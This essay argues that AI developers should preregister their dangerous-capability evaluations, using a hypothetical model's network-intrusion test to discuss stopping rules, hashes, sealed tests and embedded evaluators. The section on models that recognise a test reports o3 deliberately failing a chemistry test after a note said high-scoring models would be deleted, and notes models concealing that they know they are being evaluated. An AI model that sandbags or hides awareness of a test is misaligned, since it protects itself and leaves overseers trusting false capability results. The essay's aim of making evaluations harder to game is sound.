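| What each result triggers | No successes: the claim stands and ordinary safeguards apply. One or two on the best network: unresolved, so strict safeguards apply until a new registered test. Three or more: Tessel has crossed the threshold and strict safeguards apply. A void test, or a failed check on the engineers, counts as unresolved |
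| Stopping rule | Run all 600 attempts unless Tessel succeeds three times on one network |
| Deviations | Record the date, the reason and which results the developer had seen. Report the original analysis alongside the new one |
| Earlier runs | The engineers tried 22 prompts on an earlier checkpoint, which took over one practice network. Nobody has run any version on the test networks |
| Assumptions and limits | Does not cover attackers who guide Tessel or spend more on tokens. Expires after six months |

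The threshold determines the number of attempts. If Tessel had a 5% chance of success on each attempt at a network, the chance that it would fail all 60 is 4.6% (0.95⁶⁰). The developer uses the result from the network where Tessel succeeds most often because an average can obscure a dangerous result. If Tessel succeeded in 30 of its 60 attempts on one network and never on the others, its average would be only 5%.

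This rule is strict. After a single success in 60 attempts, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 7.7%, so the developer can no longer rule out 5%. Even a model that succeeds on average once in a thousand attempts has a 45% chance of at least one success in the 600. The developer could reasonably find this too cautious and plan 93 attempts per network, which would allow one success on each while keeping the upper bound just below 5%.

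But it has to choose before the test. Suppose it plans 60 attempts, sees one success and only then decides to run another 33, clearing the network if those all fail. Each step would seem sensible to the people taking it, but together they would raise the chance that a model with a 5% success rate gets through from 4.6% to 7.3%.

The stopping rule deliberately treats success and failure differently. Testing can stop once Tessel has succeeded three times on one network, because further attempts can't change the verdict, but the developer has to keep going if the first 200 attempts fail. A void test leaves the strict safeguards in place for a similar reason, since otherwise a developer could escape them by testing badly.

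Outside experts read the successes because models sometimes cheat. The International Network's guidance warns that a model may, for example, find a solution file left in the test environment. Tessel's developer might want to discount such a success, perhaps rightly. The experts can judge whether to discount it more fairly if they don't know whether it is the first success on that network or the third. They also read some of the failures, in case Tessel failed only because the software crashed.

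The registration includes a rule for deviations because some fields will be wrong by the time the test starts, especially if the model is still in training.

### Testing in private first

The obvious way to cheat is to run the whole test privately and register it only after Tessel passes. A drug company would struggle to do this because it can't recruit 400 patients in secret, but an AI developer might run its 600 attempts over a weekend. PREP-Eval schedules pilots after registration so that any resulting changes are on record, but the protocol can't stop a developer from running other pilots beforehand.

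Vaccaro would require researchers to disclose how many prompts they tried, which models they tested and whether early results shaped the plan. Trying fifteen prompts and reporting one is not necessarily wrong, but readers should know about the other fourteen. Vaccaro accepts that dishonest researchers can lie on the form, but argues that a dated record makes lying riskier, particularly if they also have to share their raw outputs.

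Any success counts against a rule-out claim, however it came about, so the form can simply require developers to state whether any version of the model has ever done the task, under any set-up. This makes it harder for developers to deceive themselves as well as others. An engineer who could easily decide that an abandoned prompt wasn't worth mentioning would find it much harder to decide that about a successful break-in.

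Run logs would let somebody check the answers in a registration. The International Network recommends that evaluators keep full logs, including model and code versions, and label each run as debugging, development or final. If the developer's systems create these logs automatically and an outsider can inspect them, the developer would have to delete or mislabel records to conceal a pilot, and several employees might notice. But because the developer owns the computers, an outsider can't tell from the logs alone whether any are missing. The outsider would need to compare them with records of how much computing power the company used.

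A stronger safeguard is for an outside contractor to hold the only copy of the test, so that nobody at the developer can try Tessel on the ten networks beforehand. The developer could still build similar networks, discover that Tessel is bad at attacking old Windows servers, and ask for networks full of them. So the contractor should also choose the tasks, or draw them at random from a larger set after the developer has registered. Active Site did something similar when it used a public source of randomness to assign participants to groups.

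As another deterrent, Carro and colleagues suggest letting reviewers demand changes to the plan. If a reviewer tells Tessel's developer to double the token budget, a private run with the old budget no longer guarantees a pass. This works only if reviewers are willing to ask for changes that matter and the developer has to make them.

### Plans and questions that have to stay secret

Another objection is that publishing a plan could do harm. A detailed protocol for testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon might help someone make one. Published questions can also end up in a model's training data, which usually raises scores and so would tend to cause false alarms in a capability evaluation. But a developer that knew the questions could train its model to fail them.

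Publishing much of Tessel's entry would do no harm. Knowing that the developer will make 60 attempts, or that three successes cross the threshold, wouldn't help anyone break into a network. The sensitive parts are the networks, the tools and the prompts. A developer could protect those in one of several ways and publish the rest on the day it registers.

One option is an embargoed registration, in which the developer deposits the full plan with an outside body that records the date and withholds the content for a period. The Open Science Framework lets researchers keep a plan hidden until they choose to reveal it. An AI developer shouldn't have that choice, because it could leave an awkward plan hidden forever. It would be better to publish the plan on a fixed date or when the model is released. Details that are still dangerous by then could stay sealed to everyone except approved reviewers.

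A cryptographic hash lets the developer keep its plan private before the test and prove afterwards what the plan was. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. SHA-256, which is widely used, always produces 64. Changing "60 attempts" to "59 attempts" in the plan would produce a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. Tessel's developer publishes the string before the test and the plan afterwards. Anyone can then run the plan through the same function, and if the strings match, the plan hasn't changed since the developer published the hash.

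If most of the plan is already public, an outsider could find a single missing number by hashing the plan with every plausible value until the result matched the published hash. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it, and revealing that string along with the plan.

A more serious weakness is that a hash doesn't show how many plans the developer wrote. The developer could write five plans, publish their hashes in five obscure places, run the tests and reveal only the plan that Tessel passed. That plan would still match its hash. A hash also doesn't prove that the plan came before the test, and the developer can still withhold a plan that produced bad results.

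A single public list would fix part of this if the developer had to name the model and capability in every entry and open all its entries by a set date. Anyone could then see that it had registered five plans for Tessel and ask about the other four. With embargoed registration, the outside body would also already hold all five texts, but it could leak material that may be dangerous.

The test questions need to stay hidden even after the plan is public if anyone wants to use them again. NIST has begun a programme that tests models on data their developers can't see. For now it covers image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety (Defense One, 2026), so it doesn't test for dangerous capabilities. Participation is voluntary, and the first of four phases accepts only a limited number of models, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

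An evaluator can't easily keep questions secret from the developer whose model has to answer them. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the questions pass through them. If it runs on the evaluator's computers, the developer has to hand over the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), which a rival could copy. Evaluators have mostly relied on contracts and on developers' promises not to log their prompts.

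Google DeepMind tried a technical solution in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test of a Gemini Flash Lite model with partners that included Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The test ran in a sealed computing environment that hid the confidential questions from Google and the model's weights from the evaluators. Cryptographic checks were meant to assure both sides of this. (In drug trials, "double-blind" means that neither the patient nor the doctor knows who is getting the drug.) The environment was a Google Cloud product, so the evaluators still had to place some trust in Google.

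A sealed test could make elicitation harder. Engineers improve a prompt by reading failed attempts, and Google's engineers can't read attempts at questions they aren't allowed to see. Evaluators who can't change the weights also can't train the model to stop refusing. Tessel's developer would avoid these problems by doing the elicitation work on the six practice networks and sending the finished set-up into the sealed environment. This works only if the practice networks are similar enough to the real ones for the same techniques to succeed.

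Double-blind testing also doesn't prevent selective reporting. The developer could submit five versions of Tessel and publish the result for one, or the evaluators could run five secret tests and report the one they preferred. To catch this, the environment would have to count every run and publish the total, so that readers could compare it with the 600 attempts in the plan.

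## Whether a plan can be fixed before the model is known

Preregistration could make capability evaluations worse, because testers bring out a model's best performance by adapting their methods to it, which they can't do before they have the model. Suppose Tessel's developer registers the prompt that worked best on its previous model, and Tessel scores 35% with it. An engineer then finds that letting Tessel keep notes between steps raises the score to 65%. If the developer had to stick to the registered prompt, it would report 35% and miss a dangerous ability.

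Government testers accept that parts of an evaluation may have to be adjusted to the model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that testing a model with an unsuitable prompt reveals little about what it could do with a better one. Evaluators may have to revise their prompts over several runs to reduce refusals or make the task clearer. They may also have to revise how they grade open-ended answers after seeing the kinds of answers the model gives. Anthropic may have had similar difficulties in mind when it said it couldn't yet specify in detail which evaluations would decide whether a model had crossed a threshold.

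This is a good reason not to register an exact prompt months ahead, but a plan can leave the prompt open and still fix much else.

### Separate tasks for tuning and testing

The Network distinguishes between how a model produces its answers and how evaluators judge them. The judging should be the same for every model, but the prompts and settings can differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do. So Tessel's developer can commit to its grading rules, its threshold and what each result will trigger before its engineers work out the prompt.

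The developer needs three sets of tasks for this. The engineers use exploratory tasks to learn how the model behaves, for instance that it misreads long instructions. They use tuning tasks to compare prompts and tools. They run the evaluation tasks only after settling on a set-up, and the reported score comes from those tasks alone.

Without this separation, luck distorts the score. Suppose the engineers try 20 prompts on the same 50 questions, and Tessel's true success rate is 40% with each. If chance affects each prompt's score independently, the best prompt will score about 53% on average and the worst about 27%. A developer could report either figure, depending on what it wanted to show. On 50 fresh questions, both prompts should average about 40%.

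Using fresh questions corrects for lucky results, but not for a poorly written prompt. If a prompt really does make Tessel perform worse, it will do so on the evaluation tasks too.

Machine learning researchers have tried a two-stage form of registration that fits this arrangement. In *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, Jessica Hullman describes a protocol that she and four colleagues designed for people who train predictive models. Before training, the researchers record the problem, the data, the measures of success and the baselines. They leave the choice of method open, because committing to it then would be needlessly restrictive. After training, but before they open the test data, they record the method they chose.

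Six doctoral students used the protocol to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. Several needed reminders to be specific about their measures of success. Afterwards, the team asked the students what they would have tried if their test results had been disappointing. Three described steps, such as adjusting the model and running it on the test data again, that would probably have made the results unreliable unless the steps were fully reported. The team had already explained the purpose of preregistration and walked them through the forms. Hullman concluded that specifying parts of the work in advance isn't always enough to prevent the problem, and that preregistration remains an honour system.

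An AI developer could do better than an honour system if the contractor holding the evaluation tasks withheld them until the developer filed its second form, with the final prompt and software.

### Rules for changing the plan

A developer can foresee some changes and decide in advance how to respond to them. Vaccaro allows for this with staged registration, in which researchers register an initial design along with rules for later stages. In one example, researchers give the model 500 more tokens of context if pilot accuracy is below 20%, and switch to harder questions from a reserve set if it is above 90%.

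For Tessel's network test, with its six practice networks, the rules might look like this.

| What happens on the practice networks | What the engineers must do |
|---|---|
| Tessel refuses more than 5% of attempts | Train out the refusals and start tuning again |
| Tessel runs out of tokens in more than a fifth of attempts | Double the token budget |
| Tessel takes over none of the six networks | Bring in an outside team for two weeks |
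| Tessel takes over five or six | Skip the test and treat the threshold as crossed |

Under each rule, the developer either strengthens the test or gives up the claim that Tessel is safe. The developer should not add a rule that cuts the token budget if costs run high, because it could then weaken the test while still following its plan.

Drug companies already run trials like this, called adaptive trials. The company may change the number of patients, drop a dose or stop early based on interim results, and regulators accept this if the protocol set out the rules beforehand. The rules have to account for checking the data more than once. If velatrine's maker tests for a benefit halfway through and again at the end, and claims success if either result is significant at the 5% level, a useless drug has about an 8.3% chance of passing. Requiring a p-value below about 0.029 at each test brings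 that chance back to 5%.

Adaptive trials are a limited precedent because they allow only a short list of changes that a statistician can describe in advance. Good elicitation depends heavily on ideas that nobody has listed, such as the engineer's idea of letting Tessel keep notes.

A developer can register only a minimum effort, such as three weeks' work by four engineers, and leave the engineers free to do more. If someone has a better idea in week four, or after the test, the developer tries it and reports the higher score. If lucky guesses could explain the improvement, the developer checks the result on new tasks.

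This answers most of the objection, because a plan that sets only a minimum never stops anyone from finding a capability. But a developer that has done its three weeks and got a reassuring score has little reason to spend a fourth, so the minimum may become the amount everyone does. Hours are also a poor measure of skill. In a LessWrong discussion under the post *model evals for dangerous capabilities*, one participant suggested that companies should at least show that their scaffolding is as good as some baseline. If a public scaffold exists for the test, they can run the model in that as well as in their own. A company could then keep its best methods secret while giving outsiders some evidence that it had tried.

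### Preregistering for the next model

Preregistration usually works because the data don't exist yet, but a researcher can query a released language model as often as she likes before registering anything. To address this, *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers settle their prompts and analysis using current models, register them along with the criteria a future model must meet, and run the real analysis on the first qualifying model released afterwards.

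Thomas and colleagues had in mind research that uses a language model as a measuring instrument. For example, a scientist might use a model to assess from food diaries whether a diet programme worked, and keep rewording the prompt until the result was positive. To test whether such manipulation still works when the model is changed, they chose two tasks in which they knew there was no real effect.

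In one task, models classified each of 100 scientific peer reviews as written by a human or an AI. The reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the team assumed humans had written them all. In the other task, models picked the lower-calorie day from each of 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days. Nobody had tried to change what these people ate, so the second day should have been lower about half the time.

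The team ran 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, in 11 configurations each. The configurations differed in prompt wording, the randomness of the answers and whether the model saw one item or ten at a time. Some prompts were slanted, such as one that described the second day as a follow-up on which people might have switched to healthier food. Some models gave too few valid answers in some configurations, so the table counts only usable runs.

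| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | 0% written by AI | Second day lower in 50% of pairs |
| Counted as a false result | 3% or more | 53% or more |
| Usable runs | 197 | 184 |
| False results | 23 (12%) | 44 (24%) |
| False results that did not recur on the next model | 17 of 23 (74%) | 32 of 44 (73%) |

When Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the peer reviews ten at a time, for example, it attributed 13% of them to AI. The next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, attributed none with the same prompt.

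Fourteen of the models were already available when the team registered its plan on 25 March 2026. Six days later, xAI released Grok 4.20, the first model to qualify. Seven configurations had produced a false result on the last model before registration, but six of them did not produce one on Grok 4.20.

Thomas and colleagues also considered a cleverer cheat, who registers either the configuration with the most extreme result on the latest model or the one that has worked most often so far. At least 60% of the false results still failed to recur, and at least 50% did within any single company's models, though those samples were small. The method didn't seem to hide real effects either. When the team resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower in most pairs, the next model showed the difference about as often as a repeat run of the same model. The method does require waiting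 for the next release, which took a median of about ten days.

The food diary results are weaker evidence than they look. Tossing a coin for each of the 100 pairs would give 53% or more about 31% of the time. Configurations that produced a false result on one model did so again on the next in 12 of 44 cases (27%), hardly more often than the 24% for all runs, so most of those false results were probably due to chance. The peer reviews give better evidence that manipulations partly transfer, since 26% of the false results recurred, while 12% of all runs gave a false result.

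The case for committing in advance still holds, because a dishonest researcher can exploit luck as well as a slanted prompt. Waiting for a newer model wouldn't have been enough alone, since four of the six later models still gave a false result in at least one configuration. But a fresh set of diaries would have exposed many of the lucky results without a new model. An AI developer may get much of the same protection by keeping some questions in reserve.

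Tessel's developer would get less from the rest of the scheme because it builds the next model itself. Thomas and colleagues could not have tried Grok 4.20 before they registered, but the developer could test dozens of unfinished versions of Tessel's successor before registering a plan for it. The developer also decides when the successor comes out, and could even train the model to do badly on the registered test.

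A capability evaluation also differs because it measures the model itself. If Tessel's successor gets a different score from Tessel, its abilities may really be different. By contrast, a peer review from 2020 was written by a human, whichever model reads it, so if two models disagree about who wrote it, at least one is wrong. The finding that protects researchers also creates a problem for a developer with a frozen plan, because if a prompt tuned to one model often stops working on the next, a test designed around Tessel may understate what its successor can do.

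The scheme would suit outside evaluators better than in-house ones. A government institute could register its tasks, grading and minimum effort before a company gave it access to a new model, so it couldn't have based those choices on the model's results. It would still need time to tune its prompts once the model arrived.

### The case against preregistration

Horton and colleagues, the economists Vaccaro quotes, saw little point in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar to run. Vaccaro argues that the low cost makes it easier to fish for results, and draws a fair comparison with systematic reviews of medical studies. Researchers widely support registering these reviews, even though anyone can redo one at almost no cost, because the choice of which studies to include can change the answer.

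Some psychologists have objected that predicting a result in advance doesn't improve the theory behind the prediction. Likewise, a developer that tests exploit writing but overlooks stolen passwords can follow its plan perfectly and still miss the danger. Registration isn't meant to replace thinking about the threat, but a dated statement of a bad theory at least gives critics something specific to criticize.

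*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) presents arguments for and against preregistration in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, as a dialogue between two invented philosophers. One problem it raises is when to register. The obvious deadline for a drug trial is when the first patient joins, but language researchers mostly reuse existing datasets, which they may have already explored. For an AI evaluation, the closest equivalent to the first patient joining is the first run on tasks that the developer has never seen.

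Søgaard and colleagues also worry that people who have publicly predicted a result will become attached to it and interpret the evidence in its favor. A company that announces it expects to show Tessel is safe would be under more pressure to do so. It could avoid some of this pressure by registering a question and a decision rule without a prediction.

Their sceptic also argues that preregistration doesn't make negative findings easier to establish. A researcher who wants to show that a technique doesn't help still has to try every reasonable way of using it, much as a developer making a rule-out claim does.

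Søgaard and colleagues would reserve preregistration for research where mistakes do serious harm, such as tools that support medical or legal decisions, and leave the rest of the field free to explore and be wrong. Capability evaluations seem to belong in the first group. However, their reasoning assumes that the harmful mistake is a false positive, and that avoiding it is worth missing some real effects. In a test for dangerous capabilities, the harmful mistake is missing a real effect. Their argument therefore supports a plan that makes developers search harder, and counts against one that merely limits which analyses they may run.

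Agreement on good practice would make plans easier to write and to criticise. Evals-Consensus, an initiative that describes itself as seeking common evaluation practices, drew on people from government, industry and academia. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see a summary of one another's views between rounds. *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) described the initiative's procedure as in effect preregistered. Romero, Orallo and colleagues (2026), in *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest*, report that the initiative has now published its first guidance, which covers how evaluators should construct, document, maintain, use and report their tests. With a shared standard, a developer could register only its departures from it, and critics could concentrate on those.

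### Discoveries nobody planned for

Some of the most useful findings about AI models have come from exploratory research. Søgaard and colleagues cite a 2019 study which found that a model trained on many languages could apply what it had learned in one language to another, even between different scripts, and that this worked best between languages with similar structures. The sceptic in their dialogue doubts that the researchers could have known beforehand which patterns would matter.

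Vaccaro answers that preregistration doesn't forbid exploration. Researchers may report unexpected findings if they label them as exploratory, and can then register a follow-up study to confirm them. A surprising result confirmed this way is more convincing than one the researchers pretend to have expected.

This works well for ordinary science, but a safety evaluation needs a different order of events. Suppose that during the network test Tessel makes no progress on its assigned targets but finds a way out of the test environment. The plan didn't mention this, and it happened only once. The developer should apply stricter safeguards immediately and confirm the finding afterwards, because waiting could do much more harm than a false alarm. The registration can include a general rule that any sign of a dangerous ability counts, whether or not the plan anticipated it. An unplanned finding that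 is reassuring should count only after a new registered test confirms it.

### Models that recognise a test

Adapting the prompt to the model won't help much if the model is deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. *Evaluation Awareness*, a report by O'Brien from the think tank IAPS, describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models. They gave OpenAI's o3 a chemistry test along with a hidden note stating that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the right answers and then deliberately failed the test, although nobody had told it to protect itself.

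A model can only do this selectively if it can tell when someone is testing it, and models are getting better at that. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It revealed that it thought it was in a test in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A model may still do its best on a test it has recognised. But a developer that discarded only the runs in which the model mentioned being tested would probably keep most of the runs in which it had noticed.

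Registration may make this slightly worse, because if the developer publishes its test in detail and the text enters training data, later models may recognise the test more easily. That is another reason to keep the tasks and prompts sealed. A frozen test has a similar weakness, because this year's model may recognise a scenario as artificial even if last year's did not. The engineers need permission to make the test more realistic, and they should record each change and when they made it.

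The plan can also specify what the developer will do if it suspects sandbagging. It might require someone to read a sample of the model's reasoning in failed attempts, and treat the result as unresolved if the model appears to have failed on purpose. Independent evaluators with access to a model's internal activity may be able to suppress its awareness of the test and see whether its score rises, and O'Brien recommends giving them that access. Much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading models' reasoning, and O'Brien warns that competition may push developers towards models that no longer reason in readable text. A developer that used such a model would have to register another way to show that the model was not sandbagging.

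## Who would check the registration and what would follow a breach

Tessel's developer could register a careful plan for its network test and then ignore it. Registration would deter this only if someone was likely to notice and the developer would then face consequences.

In drug research, journal editors could refuse to publish an unregistered trial, regulators had the raw data and could refuse to approve the drug, and outside researchers could compare articles with earlier documents.

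AI developers face weaker checks than sponsors of drug trials do. They publish safety reports on their own websites, so no journal editor can reject a report, and in many places they can release a model without a licence. Outsiders could compare a plan with a report, as the COMPare team did for drug trials, but the records that would expose a hidden test run are on the developer's own computers.

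### What a checker could catch

| Breach | Who could notice | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| The report uses a different threshold from the plan | Any reader | The plan and the report |
| The developer registers a test and never reports it | Whoever runs the registry | A due date for each entry |
| The developer releases a model without registering a test | Anyone | A rule about which models need one |
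| The developer runs the test privately, then registers it | Somebody with inside access | Run logs and records of computing use |

The first three checks would take little work. If six developers each released ten models a year and registered three evaluations per model, there would be 180 entries to check. At seven hours each, the longest COMPare spent on a trial, that would take 1,260 hours a year, less than one full-time job. AI reports may take longer to check, but an AI registry would still be far smaller than a drug registry.

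A private rehearsal is much harder to catch, because comparing public documents would not reveal it.

### What laws and agreements require now

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Developers that sign it must explain in their frameworks how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable, and must report on new models to the European Commission's AI Office. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes an appendix under which "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" must also test models. The code therefore requires signatories to set some decision rules early and have outsiders test their models, but it doesn't require them to file a dated protocol and analysis plan before each evaluation.

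California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. Neither law, as enacted, requires a developer to commit to an analysis plan before running a test.

SB 53 could still help indirectly. If a developer wrote registration into its framework, California could enforce that promise. This also gives developers a reason to leave it out. Existing frameworks already qualify their promises of outside testing. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise it "as appropriate", and OpenAI "when available and feasible". A breach of either promise would be hard to prove.

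Illinois has gone further on checking with SB 315, which requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the law. The section that Charnock and colleagues quote also requires developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but it doesn't mention registered plans. Other governments may follow, since News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits.

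The US government also has a voluntary testing framework, which grew out of a June 2026 executive order. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reported that companies could give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models, but that the government gained no power to approve or block a release. Officials finished the framework by 1 August, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that they then declined to publish it.

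In September the government released 132 pages of records after the advocacy group Protect Democracy requested them and sued. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, thought the records revealed very little, so outsiders can't tell whether the framework asks developers to commit to anything in advance. Keeping test questions secret has benefits, but the government could publish its rules on timing and reporting without revealing the questions.

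The newest mechanism is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page agreement that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control: companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess it as well, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole process. Amazon and Microsoft, which also have safety frameworks, did not sign.

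In December the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have held a board committee meeting. But the pledges remain voluntary, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

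None of the accord's reported terms requires a company to commit to its evaluation plans. The January standards would be a convenient place to add this requirement, since the companies are still writing them and the new auditors will need something definite to audit. However, the standards may focus on other matters, as the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* emphasises controls on models' alignment and on their access to computer systems, rather than tests of what they can do.

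### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with nearly the same access as staff. They could look for signs that the company had privately run an evaluation before registering it, which a public registry would not show.

The first attempts were small. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices but couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

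Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues report that he considered them key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices, and a registered plan would be one such practice. In October Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. The company compared the METR staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but unlike those banks, it isn't required by law to let its evaluators in.

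Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December.

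NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the programme as much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026) reached the same conclusion in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, though he was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily let in credible organisations and that they were doing valuable work.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) had already set out what evaluators wanted. The open letter has more than 100 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The table compares some of its conditions with the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

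| The letter's condition | Transluce's terms at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| No payment that depends on the findings | No payment at all, though OpenAI covers computing costs and approves the staff |
| Access equal to that of senior staff doing similar work | A handful of models, selected evaluations, many transcripts and some safety documents. OpenAI decides whether to grant more |
| Redactions only for a few reasons, such as security and privacy | OpenAI may request redaction of any non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |
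| Prompt, unfiltered contact with the board | Disputes start with a contact at OpenAI, but Transluce can eventually go to the board's safety committee, which also receives the full report |
| Protection from retaliation | Not among the published terms |

Transluce acknowledged that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, but it will disclose what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo may also explain publicly what limited its work. These disclosures let readers discount a reassuring finding if the evaluators couldn't see much.

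Apollo's pilot will investigate whether models try to subvert the people and systems that control them, and Transluce's will examine OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Charnock and colleagues also recommend starting with alignment, security and the monitoring of AI agents. These are sensible priorities after a year of incidents. But neither pilot deals mainly with capability thresholds, and neither Apollo nor Transluce has the job of checking whether OpenAI chose its capability tests after seeing the results.

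### Access without a plan

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests why a developer might still need to register even if evaluators can see everything. Suppose an embedded evaluator can read every log at Tessel's developer. She finds forty runs of the network test, with different prompts, token budgets and versions of the model, and the engineers have a sensible explanation for each. Unless the engineers recorded beforehand which run would count, she can't tell whether they published the planned result or the most convenient one.

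METR had a similar problem with Anthropic's staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6. It could criticise the selective follow-up questions, but it couldn't show that Anthropic had broken a rule, because Anthropic apparently hadn't set any rules for the survey.

Evaluators could also use a registry to learn which evaluations should exist. Transluce will see internal evaluations that OpenAI has selected, so it is in much the same position as a doctor who can read only the published trials. If OpenAI had registered all its evaluations, Transluce could ask for any it hadn't been shown.

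An evaluator with many transcripts can also keep searching until she finds something alarming, or stop as soon as a search finds nothing. Apollo and Transluce have announced what they will investigate, which is a loose form of preregistration. It would be stronger if they also stated which findings would lead to which conclusions.

So embedded evaluators would be better as auditors, which registration lacks, than as a substitute for registration. Even as auditors, they may not be enough. The open letter describes embedding as a complement to public transparency and to broader access for independent researchers. If the plan is public, outsiders can also keep checking against it after a company ends the evaluators' contract.

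### Whether safety claims are ready for an audit

Apollo wants embedded evaluators to verify or falsify what developers claim about safety. It set out this approach in Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). A day later, in Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), it listed four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence:

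1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
2. Strong evaluations suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
3. The model never attempted it while the company was using it internally.
4. The developer would detect subversive reasoning.

These claims would be harder to audit than a trial's primary outcome. One log entry could disprove the third claim, but an evaluator would need very good records to confirm it. The second depends on what counts as a strong evaluation. If the developer defines "strong" after testing, almost any evaluation it has passed will seem strong enough. Registration could help by making the developer define it before testing.

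In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of verification and auditing is premature. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, and her concern is the risk that people lose control of AI. She thinks companies' claims about this risk are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove. No company's public claims cover all the important questions, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A model may do well on alignment benchmarks simply because training taught it to game them.

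Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence by forming hypotheses about the risk and testing them creatively. She wants them to publish as much of that evidence as possible, so that readers don't have to trust their judgement. She expects this to help companies copy one another's safety methods and let outside scientists join the debate about standards. It would also make it harder for a company to hire an overly friendly evaluator, because other scientists could see how good the investigation was.

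If Tessel's developer registers a poor test for subversion and follows the plan exactly, an auditor can truthfully report that the developer did what it promised. The public may take that report to mean that somebody has certified Tessel as safe. This is a strong argument against treating a passed audit as proof of safety.

Cotra's criticism is a weaker argument against registration, because a developer can register a test without anyone agreeing that it is the right one, and writing the plan may expose how vague the claim is. Some capability claims are also much more precise than the ones Cotra criticises. For example, an auditor could check today whether Tessel can copy a marked file from a simulated company's server at least 5% of the time.

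Publishing the evidence doesn't fully replace a plan either. METR tried to be as open as it could about the Hugging Face investigation and included an appendix on its methods, but Cotra notes that it didn't share its prompts or code. Even if an investigator published both, readers would struggle to know what else she had tried. For the kind of open-ended work Cotra wants, a short, dated note of the questions and the first planned analyses would probably be enough. A developer that wants to avoid expensive safeguards by ruling out a capability should have to file much more.

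### Who would keep the registry

| Holder | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Has the plan already and can post it for nothing | Could post several plans in obscure places, or replace one |
| An evaluator | Understands the plan and may have seen the logs | Depends on the developer for access, and would hold only some of the plans |
| A government body | Can make filing compulsory and may be able to store dangerous details securely | May keep everything secret, or change its policy after an election |
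| An independent archive | Has no stake in the result and can publish on a fixed date | Can't compel anyone to file, and may be a poor place for a weapons-related protocol |

The developer is the worst choice to check the registration, because the registry exists to check the developer. Evaluators are better but not fully independent. Torchbearer Community's *Evaluating AI capabilities* points out that evaluators rely on AI companies for access, timing and the terms of their confidentiality agreements. An evaluator that helped design a test would also be checking its own work.

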